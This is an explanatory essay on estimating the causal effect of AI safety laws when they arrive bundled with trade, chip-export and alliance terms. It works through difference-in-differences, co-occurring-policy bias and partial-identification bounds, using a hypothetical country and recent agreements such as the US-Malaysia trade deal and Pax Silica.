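# Estimating the causal effects of AI safety regulation when laws arrive bundled with trade and alliance terms

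## The question and the concepts it needs

AI safety regulation consists of laws that require AI developers to test their systems, report what they find and limit systems that prove dangerous. Governments often adopt such laws within months of new trade or security agreements, and sometimes a single document covers both. If AI systems then become more or less safe, the cause may be the law, the agreements or both together. Determining the cause is a problem in causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with what would have happened under different circumstances. Many of the relevant methods come from other fields, especially health policy.

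Suppose a country, Norland, passes a law requiring developers of frontier AI (the most capable current general-purpose models) to publish how they test for dangerous abilities. In the same quarter, an ally lifts its limits on selling Norland the advanced chips used to train these models, and Norland joins a security partnership whose members share intelligence about threats from AI. A year later, Norland's developers publish far more about safety than they used to. The question is how much of that increase the law caused.

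The law may explain why developers in Norland published more test results, but the chip deal and the partnership may also have contributed. Developers with more chips can run more tests and so have more results to publish, and a partner government may have asked to see those results before it shared anything. All three measures took effect in the same quarter, so their timing can't be used to separate their effects. They are the components of a package, and an observer in Norland sees only what happened under all of them at once.

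### Six terms

The *treatment* is the measure whose effect an analyst wants to know, such as Norland's AI law. The *outcome* is the quantity the treatment may change, such as a score out of 100 for how much of a fixed list of safety information the average developer publishes. The *counterfactual* is the outcome that would have occurred without the treatment, such as Norland's score this year if parliament had voted the law down. Nobody can observe that score, so an analyst has to estimate it from something observable.

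*Confounding* occurs when something else that affects the outcome tends to accompany the treatment, as the chip deal accompanies the law. *Panel data* follow the same units over several periods, such as yearly disclosure scores for thirty countries. A *quasi-experiment* compares treated and untreated units, as an experiment does, but no researcher assigned the treatment. An example would be comparing Norland with a neighbour whose parliament rejected a similar bill.

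A law can increase disclosure without making AI safer, so the choice of outcome limits what an estimate can show. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks, the published documents in which companies state how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, though the exact share deserves some caution because a language model did the first round of coding and no human coded the changes independently of the author. A developer can therefore meet a duty to publish its framework while promising less in it than before.

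### A calculation with four numbers

The usual first method for a case like Norland's is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an untreated group from the change in a treated group. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) gives its canonical form as two groups and two periods, so it needs only four averages.

Suppose Eastmark has its own AI developers but no AI law, chip deal or partnership. Norland's disclosure score went from 40 before the package to 62 after it, a rise of 22. Eastmark's score went from 45 to 53 over the same period, a rise of 8. The estimate is 22 − 8 = 14 points.

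The same result can be reached through the counterfactual, Norland's score in a world without the package. Adding the 8 points that Eastmark gained anyway, perhaps because customers everywhere had begun to ask about safety, to Norland's old score of 40 gives a counterfactual score of 48, and 62 − 48 = 14. This calculation relies on *parallel trends*, the assumption that Norland would have changed by as much as Eastmark did if Norland had adopted nothing. It does not require Norland and Eastmark to have started from the same level.

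No one can check that assumption directly, and it might fail for ordinary reasons. Governments choose when to legislate, as Baker and colleagues stress, and they do so with some knowledge of current conditions. If Norland's parliament acted because disclosure had been unusually poor over the past year, the score might have recovered without any law, and the 14-point estimate would be too high. If developers began to publish more while the bill was still in committee, the starting score of 40 already includes part of the effect, and the estimate is too low. It would also be too low if Eastmark's developers sold their models in Norland and began to disclose more to comply with its law.

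Baker and colleagues use the example of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which some states expanded in 2014 and others did not. When counties are weighted by population, the adult death rate rose by 3.7 per 100,000 in expanding states and by 6.3 in the others, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 2.6 deaths per 100,000. When every county counts equally, the estimate is an increase of 0.1 per 100,000. Neither estimate is clearly distinguishable from zero, and Baker and colleagues offer them for teaching, not as the best estimates of the expansion's effect. The weighted estimate describes the average adult, and the unweighted one describes the average county. An analyst of Norland would likewise have to choose between counting each developer once and weighting developers by their number of users.

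Suppose now that parallel trends holds exactly. The 14 points are then the effect of the whole package, which includes the chip deal and the partnership as well as the law. To attribute all 14 points to the law, an analyst would have to assume that the trade and security terms had no net effect on disclosure, so that Norland with those terms but without the law would have gained only the 8 points that Eastmark gained. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) notes that some textbooks express part of this as a separate requirement of "common shocks", meaning that whatever else happens in the period should affect both groups alike. The chip deal does not meet this requirement because it reaches only Norland.

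The best-developed evidence on how much it matters in practice to ignore the other components comes from research on opioid policy in American states. In *Methodological considerations for estimating policy effects in the context of co-occurring policies*, Griffin, Schuler and colleagues (2021) took real opioid death rates for the fifty states from 1999 to 2016 and added the effects of two imaginary policies, so they knew the true effects in advance. They then used standard regressions to estimate the effect of one policy over thousands of simulated datasets. When states adopted the two policies within about a year of each other and the regression left one out, it overstated the effect of the other by 82 or 90 percent, depending on the type of regression. Including both policies removed nearly all of the bias in the better of the two regressions, but the estimates became so imprecise that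 an analyst could easily conclude that a policy which worked had done nothing.

The omission is common. Griffin and colleagues cite a review of 145 studies of opioid policy, of which 94 controlled for no other policy. The simulation was in one respect an easier case than Norland, because adoption dates varied by state and some states had one policy for a while before the other arrived, while Norland had no such interval.

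### Three questions a policymaker might ask

Whether an estimate of the package is good enough depends on who wants to know.

A government offered the same package of law, chips and partnership wants to know whether the package worked. Difference-in-differences can answer that if the parallel trends assumption holds, without dividing the 14 points among the package's parts. A government with no prospect of a chip deal wants to know whether the law would work alone, which Norland's experience does not settle. A trade negotiator considering making chip sales conditional on an AI law wants to know whether the law works better with the trade terms than without them.

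The table below shows three imaginary versions of the facts, with the chip deal and the partnership combined as "terms". Each version fits everything an analyst can observe in Norland and Eastmark.

| What is really going on | Score with neither | Law only | Terms only | Both | Effect of law alone | Effect of law when terms are present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law and terms reinforce each other | 48 | 52 | 54 | 62 | +4 | +8 |
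| The law does most of the work | 48 | 60 | 50 | 62 | +12 | +12 |
| The terms do all of the work | 48 | 46 | 64 | 62 | −2 | −2 |

The package adds 14 points in every row. In the bottom row the law does slight harm, perhaps because developers who used to publish freely cut back to the legal minimum, so a government that copied the law without the terms would lose 2 points. Where the law and terms reinforce each other, the law adds 4 points by itself and 8 alongside the terms, and the extra 4 is the *interaction* between them. Telling which row is true requires the scores for "law only" and "terms only". Norland never had one without the other, and Eastmark had neither, so more data from these two countries would not supply those scores.

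An experimenter would fill in all four columns by randomly assigning each unit to receive one treatment, the other, both, or neither. Kormos, Lieli and Huber (2025) study this design in *Interacting Treatments With Endogenous Takeup*. Governments do not choose their AI laws or allies at random, but researchers can try to approximate the design where many jurisdictions have adopted policies separately. *Autoregressive models for panel data causal inference* (2024) does so for US state laws that require prescribers to consult a prescription database and state laws that permit medical marijuana. It models the average outcome across all states under each combination of the two policies.

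Comparing the effects of AI laws in countries with and without chip deals is not enough to answer the negotiator's question. Rubinstein, Schuler and colleagues (2026) explain the problem with such comparisons in *State policy heterogeneity analyses*, using the example of naloxone access laws, which make it easier to obtain a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Even if those laws have larger effects in states that also monitor prescriptions, a state wouldn't necessarily get more from its naloxone law by starting to monitor. States that monitor may differ in other ways that make the law more effective. Countries that obtain chip deals may likewise be richer, or have regulators with more staff, and an AI law might achieve more there with or without the chips.

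Small samples are a further obstacle. Rubinstein and colleagues write that "State policymakers rarely change one law at a time", and even a perfect experiment on the fifty states could reliably detect only large effects. With 25 states randomly given a policy and 25 left without it, a study would have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect were at least 0.8 standard deviations. Splitting the states again by whether they have some other policy raises the threshold to about 1.2. The sample for frontier AI is much smaller. Zhu counts twelve developers that published safety frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and two jurisdictions, the European Union and California, where those frameworks have gained legal force.

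Evidence on how policies interact is scarce even in fields with more data. The review *Strengthening tobacco control research* reports very limited and mixed evidence on whether tobacco policies reinforce one another, and suggests that the answer may depend on which outcome researchers examine.

Pooling several countries' packages would enlarge the sample, but the estimated effect would be harder to interpret if the packages differ. Suppose that a package with a strict AI law raises disclosure by 20 points wherever a government adopts it, and one with a mild law raises it by 8. If the two are equally common, an analyst who records both simply as "adopted a package" will find an average effect of 14, which matches neither package. The effect will also seem to vary from country to country, but only because the analyst recorded two different packages as one. Rubinstein and colleagues prove the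 general point and give a practical example, in which a single yes-or-no variable for prescription databases combines states that require prescribers to consult the database with states that only require them to register.

### Safety rules and security rules

The label "AI safety" is especially likely to cover unlike things, so two kinds of rule need separate names. AI safety rules are duties to test, report on and limit dangerous systems. AI security rules are duties to stop chips or models from reaching rivals. For example, California's frontier AI act contains a safety rule that, according to Zhu, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing risk and, if they materially modify it, to publish the new version with a justification within thirty days. If the ally that sold chips to Norland insisted that Norland inspect its data centres and block resale to certain countries,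 that would be a security rule. Packages often contain security rules even though ministers describe the whole package as a step for AI safety.

Computer scientists often draw the line between safety and security differently. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define safety as the avoidance of unintended harm and security as resilience against deliberate attack on a system's data, algorithms or operations. They illustrate the difference with a checksum, a short number computed from a message, which reveals accidental corruption but doesn't protect against an attacker who can recompute it. Protecting against the attacker requires a secret key. On their definitions, a law that requires testing before release is a safety regulation, and one that sets cybersecurity standards is a security regulation. A limit on chip exports doesn't fit either definition well, because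 it changes who can build AI systems without making any system more reliable or harder to attack. Protecting a model from theft counts as security in both vocabularies.

Usage is even looser in policy documents. Lin and colleagues point out that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts the prevention of malicious use as part of safety. That breadth may suit public discussion, but an evaluator has to know which duties a law or agreement imposes, because different duties should affect different outcomes. An evaluator would naturally look for the effect of a safety rule in test reports and limits on release, and for the effect of a security rule in the number of smuggled chips or stolen models.

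The two can also conflict. Openness about a model's weaknesses helps people who want to make it safer, but Lin and colleagues warn that it may also reveal vulnerabilities to attackers. Suppose the security partnership led Norland's developers to withhold some test results for that reason, which lowered the disclosure score by 6 points, while the law raised it by 20 and the chip deal had no effect. The difference-in-differences estimate would again be 14, and an analyst who took it for the law's effect would this time underestimate that effect.

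## What the agreements and laws tie together

Norland had one AI law, one chip deal and one partnership. The agreements that governments signed in 2025 and 2026 are more complicated. They contain many security rules and several promises to regulate AI lightly, but hardly any duties to test AI systems or report on their dangers. Legislatures imposed those duties in separate laws, sometimes within weeks of a trade deal.

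### A trade agreement that covers AI chips without naming them

The United States and Malaysia signed a trade agreement on 26 October 2025 that contains most of the relevant kinds of terms. The main text of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (American Presidency Project, 2025) covers tariffs, digital services, export controls and defence trade. It never mentions AI, but it requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". Unilateral controls are those a country imposes without first agreeing them with others, and they include the American limits on advanced AI chips. Malaysia must also ensure that its companies do not "backfill" the controls by selling restricted buyers what American companies may not.

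The United States promises less in return. If it finds that Malaysia is cooperating on security, it "may take such cooperation into account" when it administers its own export controls. Any easier access to chips would therefore come after Malaysia's duties begin, so an analyst who recorded that access as starting with the agreement would get the date wrong.

Even the agreement's date is hard to determine. It takes effect 60 days after both governments certify that their legal procedures are complete. Before they did, the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers statute, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Tracking Trump's Trade Deals* records under 20 February 2026. Malaysia's trade minister then called the agreement null and void, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Johari confirms Malaysia-US trade deal nullified* (2026). But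 a few days later, neither government had given written notice of termination, according to RANE's *Kuala Lumpur Declares Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026). By July the minister was promising to consult members of parliament before deciding on ratification, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026).

In late November 2026, an economist quoted in VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%* still described the agreement as unratified, but both governments were using it in their tariff talks. The minister argued that Malaysia deserved the promised 19 percent tariff because it had signed first, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia to seek 19% tariff ceiling in US talks until Q1 2027*. Malaysiakini's *US proposes tariffs of up to 18pct on Malaysian goods* reported that Washington had just proposed new tariffs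 of up to 18 percent, which could rise to 25 percent if it found Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory. A dataset that records no agreement until ratification would miss this bargaining, while one that records an agreement from October 2025 would count export-control duties that Malaysia did not yet owe.

*Mapping Digital Trade Provisions* (2026), from the American technology industry association CCIA, lists ten concluded agreements of this type, including Malaysia's. The others are with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan and Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations considers the agreements' focus on economic security their most novel feature, and counts matching American export controls and screening foreign investment as part of that focus.

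Signing dates are a poor guide to legal status here too. "None of these deals are actually in force," the trade expert Deborah Elms told Fortune (2026) in February. Taiwan's deal is due to take effect the day after both sides give notice, and Indonesia's 90 days after notice, according to Kelley Drye's *U.S. Signs Trade Deals with Taiwan and Indonesia*. The president's authority to make such deals without Congress is also in some doubt. The legal scholars Kathleen Claussen and Tim Meyer, quoted in IELP Blog's *What happens to all the frameworks, deals, and agreements negotiated by USTR* (2026), argue that recent administrations have made agreements on "at best shaky claims" of delegated power.

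### Chips in exchange for security

The Biden administration had tried to set terms for chip access worldwide with a single rule. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025, sorted countries into three groups. Buyers in eighteen close allies could get advanced chips with few restrictions, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost none. Most of the world, including Malaysia and India, faced national limits. A government in this middle group could double its limit by signing an arrangement with Washington that aligned its export controls and technology security with American policy. Data-centre operators could also get more chips by meeting American standards for physical security and cybersecurity.

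The rule was binding, but it had little time to affect anything. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

The withdrawal of the US AI Diffusion Rule deprived researchers of a useful comparison. Ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the eighteen allies to which the rule gave easier access to chips. Germany was on that list and Poland wasn't, so their developers would have worked under the same EU AI Act with different access to chips. A researcher could then have studied the chip terms while the law stayed the same.

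In August 2025 the European Union and the United States issued a joint statement covering both trade and chips. The United States agreed to cap tariffs on most European goods at 15 percent. The European Union said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to work towards security requirements that match American ones. Once those requirements were in place, the United States would try to make chip exports easier. The statement is a political framework, not a treaty, and CCIA still classed it as preliminary a year later.

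The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply nineteen days before the statement. The statement doesn't make chip sales and the Act conditional on each other, but an analyst comparing European developers before and after August 2025 would find both changes in that month.

The United States signed technology deals with the United Kingdom that September and with Japan and South Korea that October. These deals have a different emphasis. They are non-binding memoranda that support "pro-innovation" AI policy and joint research. They also provide for cooperation between the government institutes that study and test advanced AI models, a rare case of safety work appearing in the same document as commercial terms.

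The British memorandum, which covered cooperation on AI, was to operate alongside substantive progress on a wider trade deal. The two governments had announced that deal in May 2025, and it also covered cooperation on export controls. In December 2025 the press reported that Washington had suspended the memorandum because of trade disputes, including disagreements over food standards and Britain's tax on digital services.

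Some security terms would require new safeguards inside a partner country. In June 2026, the United Arab Emirates proposed a platform to track where American AI chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, according to MENA Startup Digest's *UAE, Qatar, and Bahrain Sign Key US-Led Pact*. It would use continuous cryptographic tracking instead of periodic audits. If the platform worked, it would make smuggling or unauthorised use easier to detect, but it would not reveal whether a model trained on those chips was dangerous.

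### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is an American-led partnership to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The United Arab Emirates, Canada, the Netherlands and the European Union attended the first meetings without joining, as The Straits Times' *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China* reported.

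Membership grew quickly. The European Commission signed for the European Union in June 2026, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). After that month's summit, the group had 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, by Bean's count in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean notes that critics call the group non-binding and unfocused and object to the absence of Canada and Mexico.

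Officials present membership in Pax Silica as part of a wider relationship with the United States. When the European Union joined, the US ambassador, Andrew Puzder, linked its accession to the previous year's trade framework and a memorandum on critical minerals, in remarks reproduced in Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026). India joined on the same day it signed a bilateral AI partnership with the United States, according to Asianet Newsable's *US-India champion pro-innovation AI approach, sign key partnership*. That partnership is part of an existing framework for defence, commerce and technology, according to NDTV's *India, US unveil ambitious AI pact to shape global tech order*. It would be hard to separate the effect on India of joining Pax Silica from the effects of these other agreements.

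The most recent instrument is the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, which the United States signed on 15 November 2026 with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the full text. The declaration uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" where most people would write "artificial intelligence", and a footnote explains that some participants mean artificial intelligence by it.

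The signatories declare a "common understanding" of the need to protect sensitive technology from theft, illicit transfer and hostile buyers, and to protect the infrastructure that AI supply chains rely on, such as ports, energy systems and communications networks. These are security aims in the sense of the previous section. The text does not require anyone to test a model, publish a result or delay a release, and it has no enforcement procedure.

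The agreement's practical content is still to be worked out. The signatories resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five, including one on pro-innovation policy and another on AI security and resilience. Participants discussed what the groups might deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

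On the same day as the declaration, the Bureau of Industry and Security released a binding rule meant to stop companies headquartered in China, and in other countries of concern, from using advanced American chips through data centres elsewhere, according to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026). If Chinese companies soon rent fewer chips in Singapore or the Emirates, the dates alone would not show which measure was responsible, but the rule is the more likely cause because it applies to companies directly and the declaration does not.

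Washington has also discussed AI safety in its economic talks with Beijing. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency channel for serious AI incidents, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The channel was not yet operating in mid-November. Bessent expected the next talks to cover warnings about safety problems and shared ways of testing advanced systems. These talks address safety more directly than anything in the San Francisco Declaration, and they involve the two governments least willing to trade chips freely.

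### Promises to regulate lightly

At the June 2026 summit, 35 governments signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Under the heading "Promoting Pro-innovation Regulation", the signatories "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test, deploy and scale "secure and trusted" AI.

MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised the declaration as a commitment to pro-growth policy over strict regulation. That is a fair reading of the political message but stronger than the wording. The signatories state only what they support, aim for, plan and aspire to, so a government could sign the declaration and still pass a demanding safety law. The European Union already had such a law, and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026)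 lists it among the members of Pax Silica that month. The declaration might still matter if ministers cite it when they argue against a new bill, but it would be difficult to observe laws that were not passed as a result.

The trade agreements contain firmer limits. Malaysia may not require American companies to hand over source code or "other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business there. If Malaysia passed a law requiring every developer to deposit its model's code with a regulator before release, American developers could object under this clause. They would have a weaker case if a regulator demanded the code for a specific investigation, because the agreement expressly allows such demands as long as the regulator guards against disclosure. A safety law that relies on inspections after an incident would therefore fit the agreement better than one that relies on approval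 before release.

Malaysia must also not discriminate against American digital services. The clause could matter for AI because many safety laws apply only to the largest developers, and most of these are American. A footnote adds that Malaysia "has the right to regulate in the public interest". IELP Blog's *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* (2026) finds basically the same clause, without the footnote, in agreements with Argentina, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia and Taiwan. Its author doubts that the footnote changes much. No AI dispute has yet tested the point, so an analyst who coded Malaysia as freer to regulate than Indonesia would be guessing.

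Clauses in the same package can therefore have opposite effects. Malaysia's export-control clause would tighten control over who gets chips, and its source-code clause could lead to a weaker AI law. If incidents neither rose nor fell after the agreement took effect, both clauses might have done nothing, or their effects might have cancelled out.

### What the counts of AI clauses measure

Researchers can find more than a handful of cases in datasets of trade agreements. About 2.5 percent of agreements worldwide had AI provisions as of January 2025, according to Global Issues' *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (2025). Of the fourteen in the Asia-Pacific region, nine had provisions specifically about AI and five mentioned it within broader cooperation.

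Khorana and Mahate use a wider definition that includes rules relevant to AI even if they don't name it. They draw on DESTA, a dataset on the design of trade agreements, and TAPED, a dataset of provisions on electronic commerce and data. They find sixteen agreements involving fifty countries and score each one on an Agreement AI Index, which measures the breadth and depth of its provisions. The index has five domains: data privacy, cross-border data flows, open government, the location of computing, and domestic data infrastructure. None of them includes a duty to find out whether a model is dangerous, so an agreement could score highly by guaranteeing free movement of data without addressing AI safety.

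Neither count is limited to binding duties. The AI article in the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, provides that the parties "shall endeavour" to promote frameworks for safe and responsible use. A government could meet that standard by publishing voluntary guidance.

Counting mentions of AI can also miss the most binding clauses. The main text of Malaysia's agreement does not contain the phrase "artificial intelligence", but its export-control clause would, once in force, oblige Malaysia to follow American rules on AI chips. Analysts studying packages would do better to record what each clause requires, of whom, from what date and with what penalty, and to search for "AI" only as a first step.

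### Making market access depend on AI rules

In most of these cases the AI law and the trade terms arrived together, but neither formally required the other. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes linking them deliberately, through an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions the way the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states supervise aviation.

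Under the scheme, states would first agree on minimum standards for civilian AI. Each state would then write the standards into its own law and supervise its own companies. The international organisation would check whether the state's rules and enforcement met the standards, and certify the state if they did. It would not license individual companies or models.

Participating states would use trade to encourage other governments to adopt the standards. They would ban imports from uncertified jurisdictions of goods that contain AI or depend on it in their supply chain. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions. A country that rejected the standards would lose export customers and perhaps access to hardware, and its exporters would have a reason to lobby for the law.

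A certification system of this kind is meant to persuade more states to regulate, and it might, but it would also make the law's own effect harder to estimate. If certification worked perfectly, all states with adequate laws, and no others, would have market access. The only exceptions would be temporary, such as a state that had passed its law and was waiting for an audit. Those waiting periods might provide the best available evidence on the law alone, provided that developers did not change their behaviour early because they expected the certificate.

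No existing agreement goes this far. The Diffusion Rule came closest in form by offering more chips to governments that aligned their policies, but its conditions covered security, not safety. In June 2026, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). If the scheme made access depend on a partner's safety law, it would put part of the 2023 proposal into practice.

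### Which combinations exist

The table records when six jurisdictions acquired each component. Japan's AI promotion act, fully in force since September 2025, barely qualifies as a safety law because it asks companies to cooperate with the government and has no penalties. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks, but the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

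| Jurisdiction | AI safety law | Trade terms | Export-control or technology-security terms | Alliance terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Aug 2025 (duties for general-purpose models) | Aug 2025 (political framework) | Aug 2025 (same document) | June 2026 (Pax Silica) |
| Japan | Sept 2025 (no penalties) | Sept 2025 (US order implementing tariff deal) | Oct 2025 (technology deal) | Dec 2025 (Pax Silica) |
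| South Korea | Jan 2026 (fines delayed) | Nov 2025 (joint fact sheet) | Oct 2025 (technology deal) | Dec 2025 (Pax Silica) |
| United Kingdom | None | May 2025 (political framework) | May 2025 (same document) | By June 2026 (Pax Silica) |
| Malaysia | None at signing | Oct 2025 (unratified) | Oct 2025 (same document) | Oct 2025 (defence-trade clause, same document) |
| California | Jan 2026 | None of its own | None of its own | None of its own |

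Neither the European Union nor any national government in the table has an AI safety law without the other components. California has a law and no agreements, but it is a poor substitute for a foreign country that passed a law and received nothing with it. California's developers are in the country that sets the limits on chip exports, so they never needed a chip deal. The table also has no jurisdiction with a law and trade terms but no security terms. Nor does it have one with none of the components. Such countries are easy to find, but few have frontier AI developers to observe.

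Britain and Malaysia have terms but no law. Comparing them with jurisdictions that have both would help isolate the law's effect if the two groups were otherwise similar, but Malaysia's terms are not in force, and Britain has an advanced AI industry and a government institute that tests models, though no statute requires the testing.

The dates are too close together for comparisons over time to be of much use. South Korea acquired all four components in under three months, Japan in a little over three and the European Union in nearly eleven. All three intervals are shorter than the one-year gap at which Griffin and colleagues' simulations still showed serious bias.

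## What can be learned in principle when several measures start at once

In the European Union, Japan and South Korea, an AI law, trade terms and security terms all arrived within a year of one another, so researchers can't use their dates to separate their effects. Simple algebra shows how much researchers can still learn from such cases, and what extra assumptions or data they would need to learn more.

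### Four possible outcomes

Y(law, terms) denotes a country's score on some measure of AI safety that runs from 0 to 100. The first entry is 1 if the country has the law and 0 if it doesn't. The second is 1 if the country has the trade, export-control and alliance terms, taken together, and 0 if it doesn't. A country then has four possible scores, only one of which occurs at any one time: Y(0,0) with neither component, Y(1,0) with the law alone, Y(0,1) with the terms alone and Y(1,1) with both.

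The effects are differences between these scores:

- Package effect: Y(1,1) − Y(0,0)
- Effect of the law alone: Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)
- Effect of the terms alone: Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)
- Interaction: [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] − [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)]

The first bracket in the interaction is the effect of the law when the terms are already present, and the second is the effect of the law alone. The package effect therefore equals the effect of the law alone, plus the effect of the terms alone, plus the interaction. In the version of the Norland example where the law and terms reinforced each other, these were 4, 6 and 4 points, which add up to the observable package effect of 14 points.

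The interaction belongs to neither component alone. If it isn't zero, a claim such as "the law produced 60 percent of the improvement" depends on a convention for assigning the interaction to the components.

Kormos and colleagues use the same kind of notation for experiments with two treatments. They find that even with randomisation, if participants can decline the treatment they are offered, the data may narrow some component effects only to a range.

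The number of possible outcomes doubles with each added component. *Causal Inference with Complex Treatments* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a bundled treatment as a list of m zeros and ones, which allows 2^m combinations. The previous section's four components (the law and the trade, export-control and alliance terms) therefore allow sixteen. Even if Malaysia's unratified terms count as present, the six jurisdictions in that section's table cover only three of these combinations: all four components, everything except the law, and the law alone.

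*Positivity* requires that every combination being compared has some chance of occurring. Wang and colleagues state it as P(T = t | X = x) > 0 for every treatment t and every set of background characteristics x. Because the condition must hold at each x, if rich countries with AI developers differ from other countries in ways that affect safety, some of those rich countries must have the law without a chip deal. Examples from other kinds of countries aren't enough.

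### Why a larger sample does not help

In an ideal study that nobody could carry out, a lottery assigns a thousand countries either the whole package or nothing. A year later, the average score is 60 in the first group and 40 in the second, so the effect of the package is 20 points. Because of the lottery, this result doesn't depend on parallel trends or on which governments choose to join agreements.

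Even this study provides no information about Y(1,0), because no country had the law alone. The thousand observed scores would be the same whether the law alone would have produced an average score of 45 or 90, so no calculation on the data can distinguish the two cases. Data from a million countries would only give more precise estimates of the 60 and the 40.

Statisticians call this a failure of *identification*, as distinct from ordinary imprecision, which more data can reduce. A regression has the same problem. Suppose an analyst fits

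score = 40 + b × law + c × terms.

The indicators for the law and the terms are always both 0 or both 1, so every pair of coefficients b (law) and c (terms) that sums to 20 fits the data equally well. The law might add 20 points and the terms nothing, or the law might subtract 5 and the terms add 25. An analyst who leaves the terms out of the equation will get b = 20, which is the effect of the whole package, not of the law alone.

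That equation already assumes that there is no interaction, so the assumption doesn't rescue the analyst. It leaves one equation with two unknowns.

### Bounds on the effect of the law

The data limit the possible size of the law's effect because the score must be between 0 and 100. *Partial identification* is the branch of statistics for finding the range of answers consistent with the data and stated assumptions.

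Without further assumptions, Y(1,0) can be anything from 0 to 100. Since Y(0,0) is 40, the effect of the law alone lies between 0 − 40 = −40 and 100 − 40 = 60. This range is as wide as the outcome scale and includes both large harms and large benefits.

Now suppose that adding the law alone can't lower the score, and that adding the terms afterwards can't either. The first condition means that Y(1,0) is at least 40. The second means that it is at most 60, the score with both the law and the terms. The effect of the law alone is then between 0 and 20. Manski (1997), in *Monotone Treatment Response*, developed bounds of this kind, assuming that more treatment never worsens the outcome.

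The table gives the ranges for this example under several assumptions.

| Assumption | Effect of law alone | Effect of law when terms are present | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores lie between 0 and 100 | −40 to 60 | −40 to 60 | −100 to 100 |
| Also, no interaction | −40 to 60 | Same as law alone | 0 |
| Or, law first and then terms: neither step lowers the score | 0 to 20 | −40 to 60 | −60 to 60 |
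| Or, neither step lowers the score in either order | 0 to 20 | 0 to 20 | −20 to 20 |

Even under the assumption in the last row, we can't tell whether the law and the terms reinforce or undermine each other, which is what the trade negotiator wanted to know.

The assumption has to be justified with an argument from outside the data. A lower score with the package than without it in the lottery would refute the assumption, but a rise of 20 points can't confirm it. The best argument would describe how each component works. If the score counts published test results, and the law orders developers to publish more of them but leaves everything else up to them, the law seems unlikely to lower the score. Extra chips make tests cheaper, so the terms might seem unlikely to lower it too.

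Either half of the assumption can be wrong. Developers may cut back to the legal minimum, as in one version of the Norland example. A trade agreement that restricts demands for source code, as Malaysia's does, could also remove an inspection power that the law relied on. The score might then be 70 with the law alone and 60 with both, so the law alone would add 30 points, which is outside the range of 0 to 20. If the outcome were accidents instead of disclosure, an analyst could hardly rule out harm from extra chips, because developers might use them to build more capable models sooner.

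An analyst who trusts only half of the assumption can still use that half to bound the law's effect. If the law alone can't do harm but the terms might, the effect lies between 0 and 60. If the terms can't do harm but the law might, it lies between −40 and 20.

Data on a third combination would help more than data on extra countries with the first two. Suppose the lottery also gave some countries the terms alone, and their average score was 55. The law would then add 60 − 55 = 5 points in countries with the terms, without any assumption about harm. The effect of the law alone could still be anywhere from 0 to 20 points under the table's last assumption, or would be 5 if the interaction were zero. Britain and Malaysia have terms but no law, so their data could help estimate at most what a law adds to existing terms, not what it would do in a country without them.

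All these figures are averages, which can hide differences between countries. A package effect of 20 might mean that every country gained 20 points, or that three quarters gained 30 and a quarter lost 10. As *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) reports, Heckman, Smith and Clements showed that without strong assumptions, data can't determine how gains and losses are distributed, since nobody observes the same country both with and without the treatment.

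### Bounds when components vary by degree

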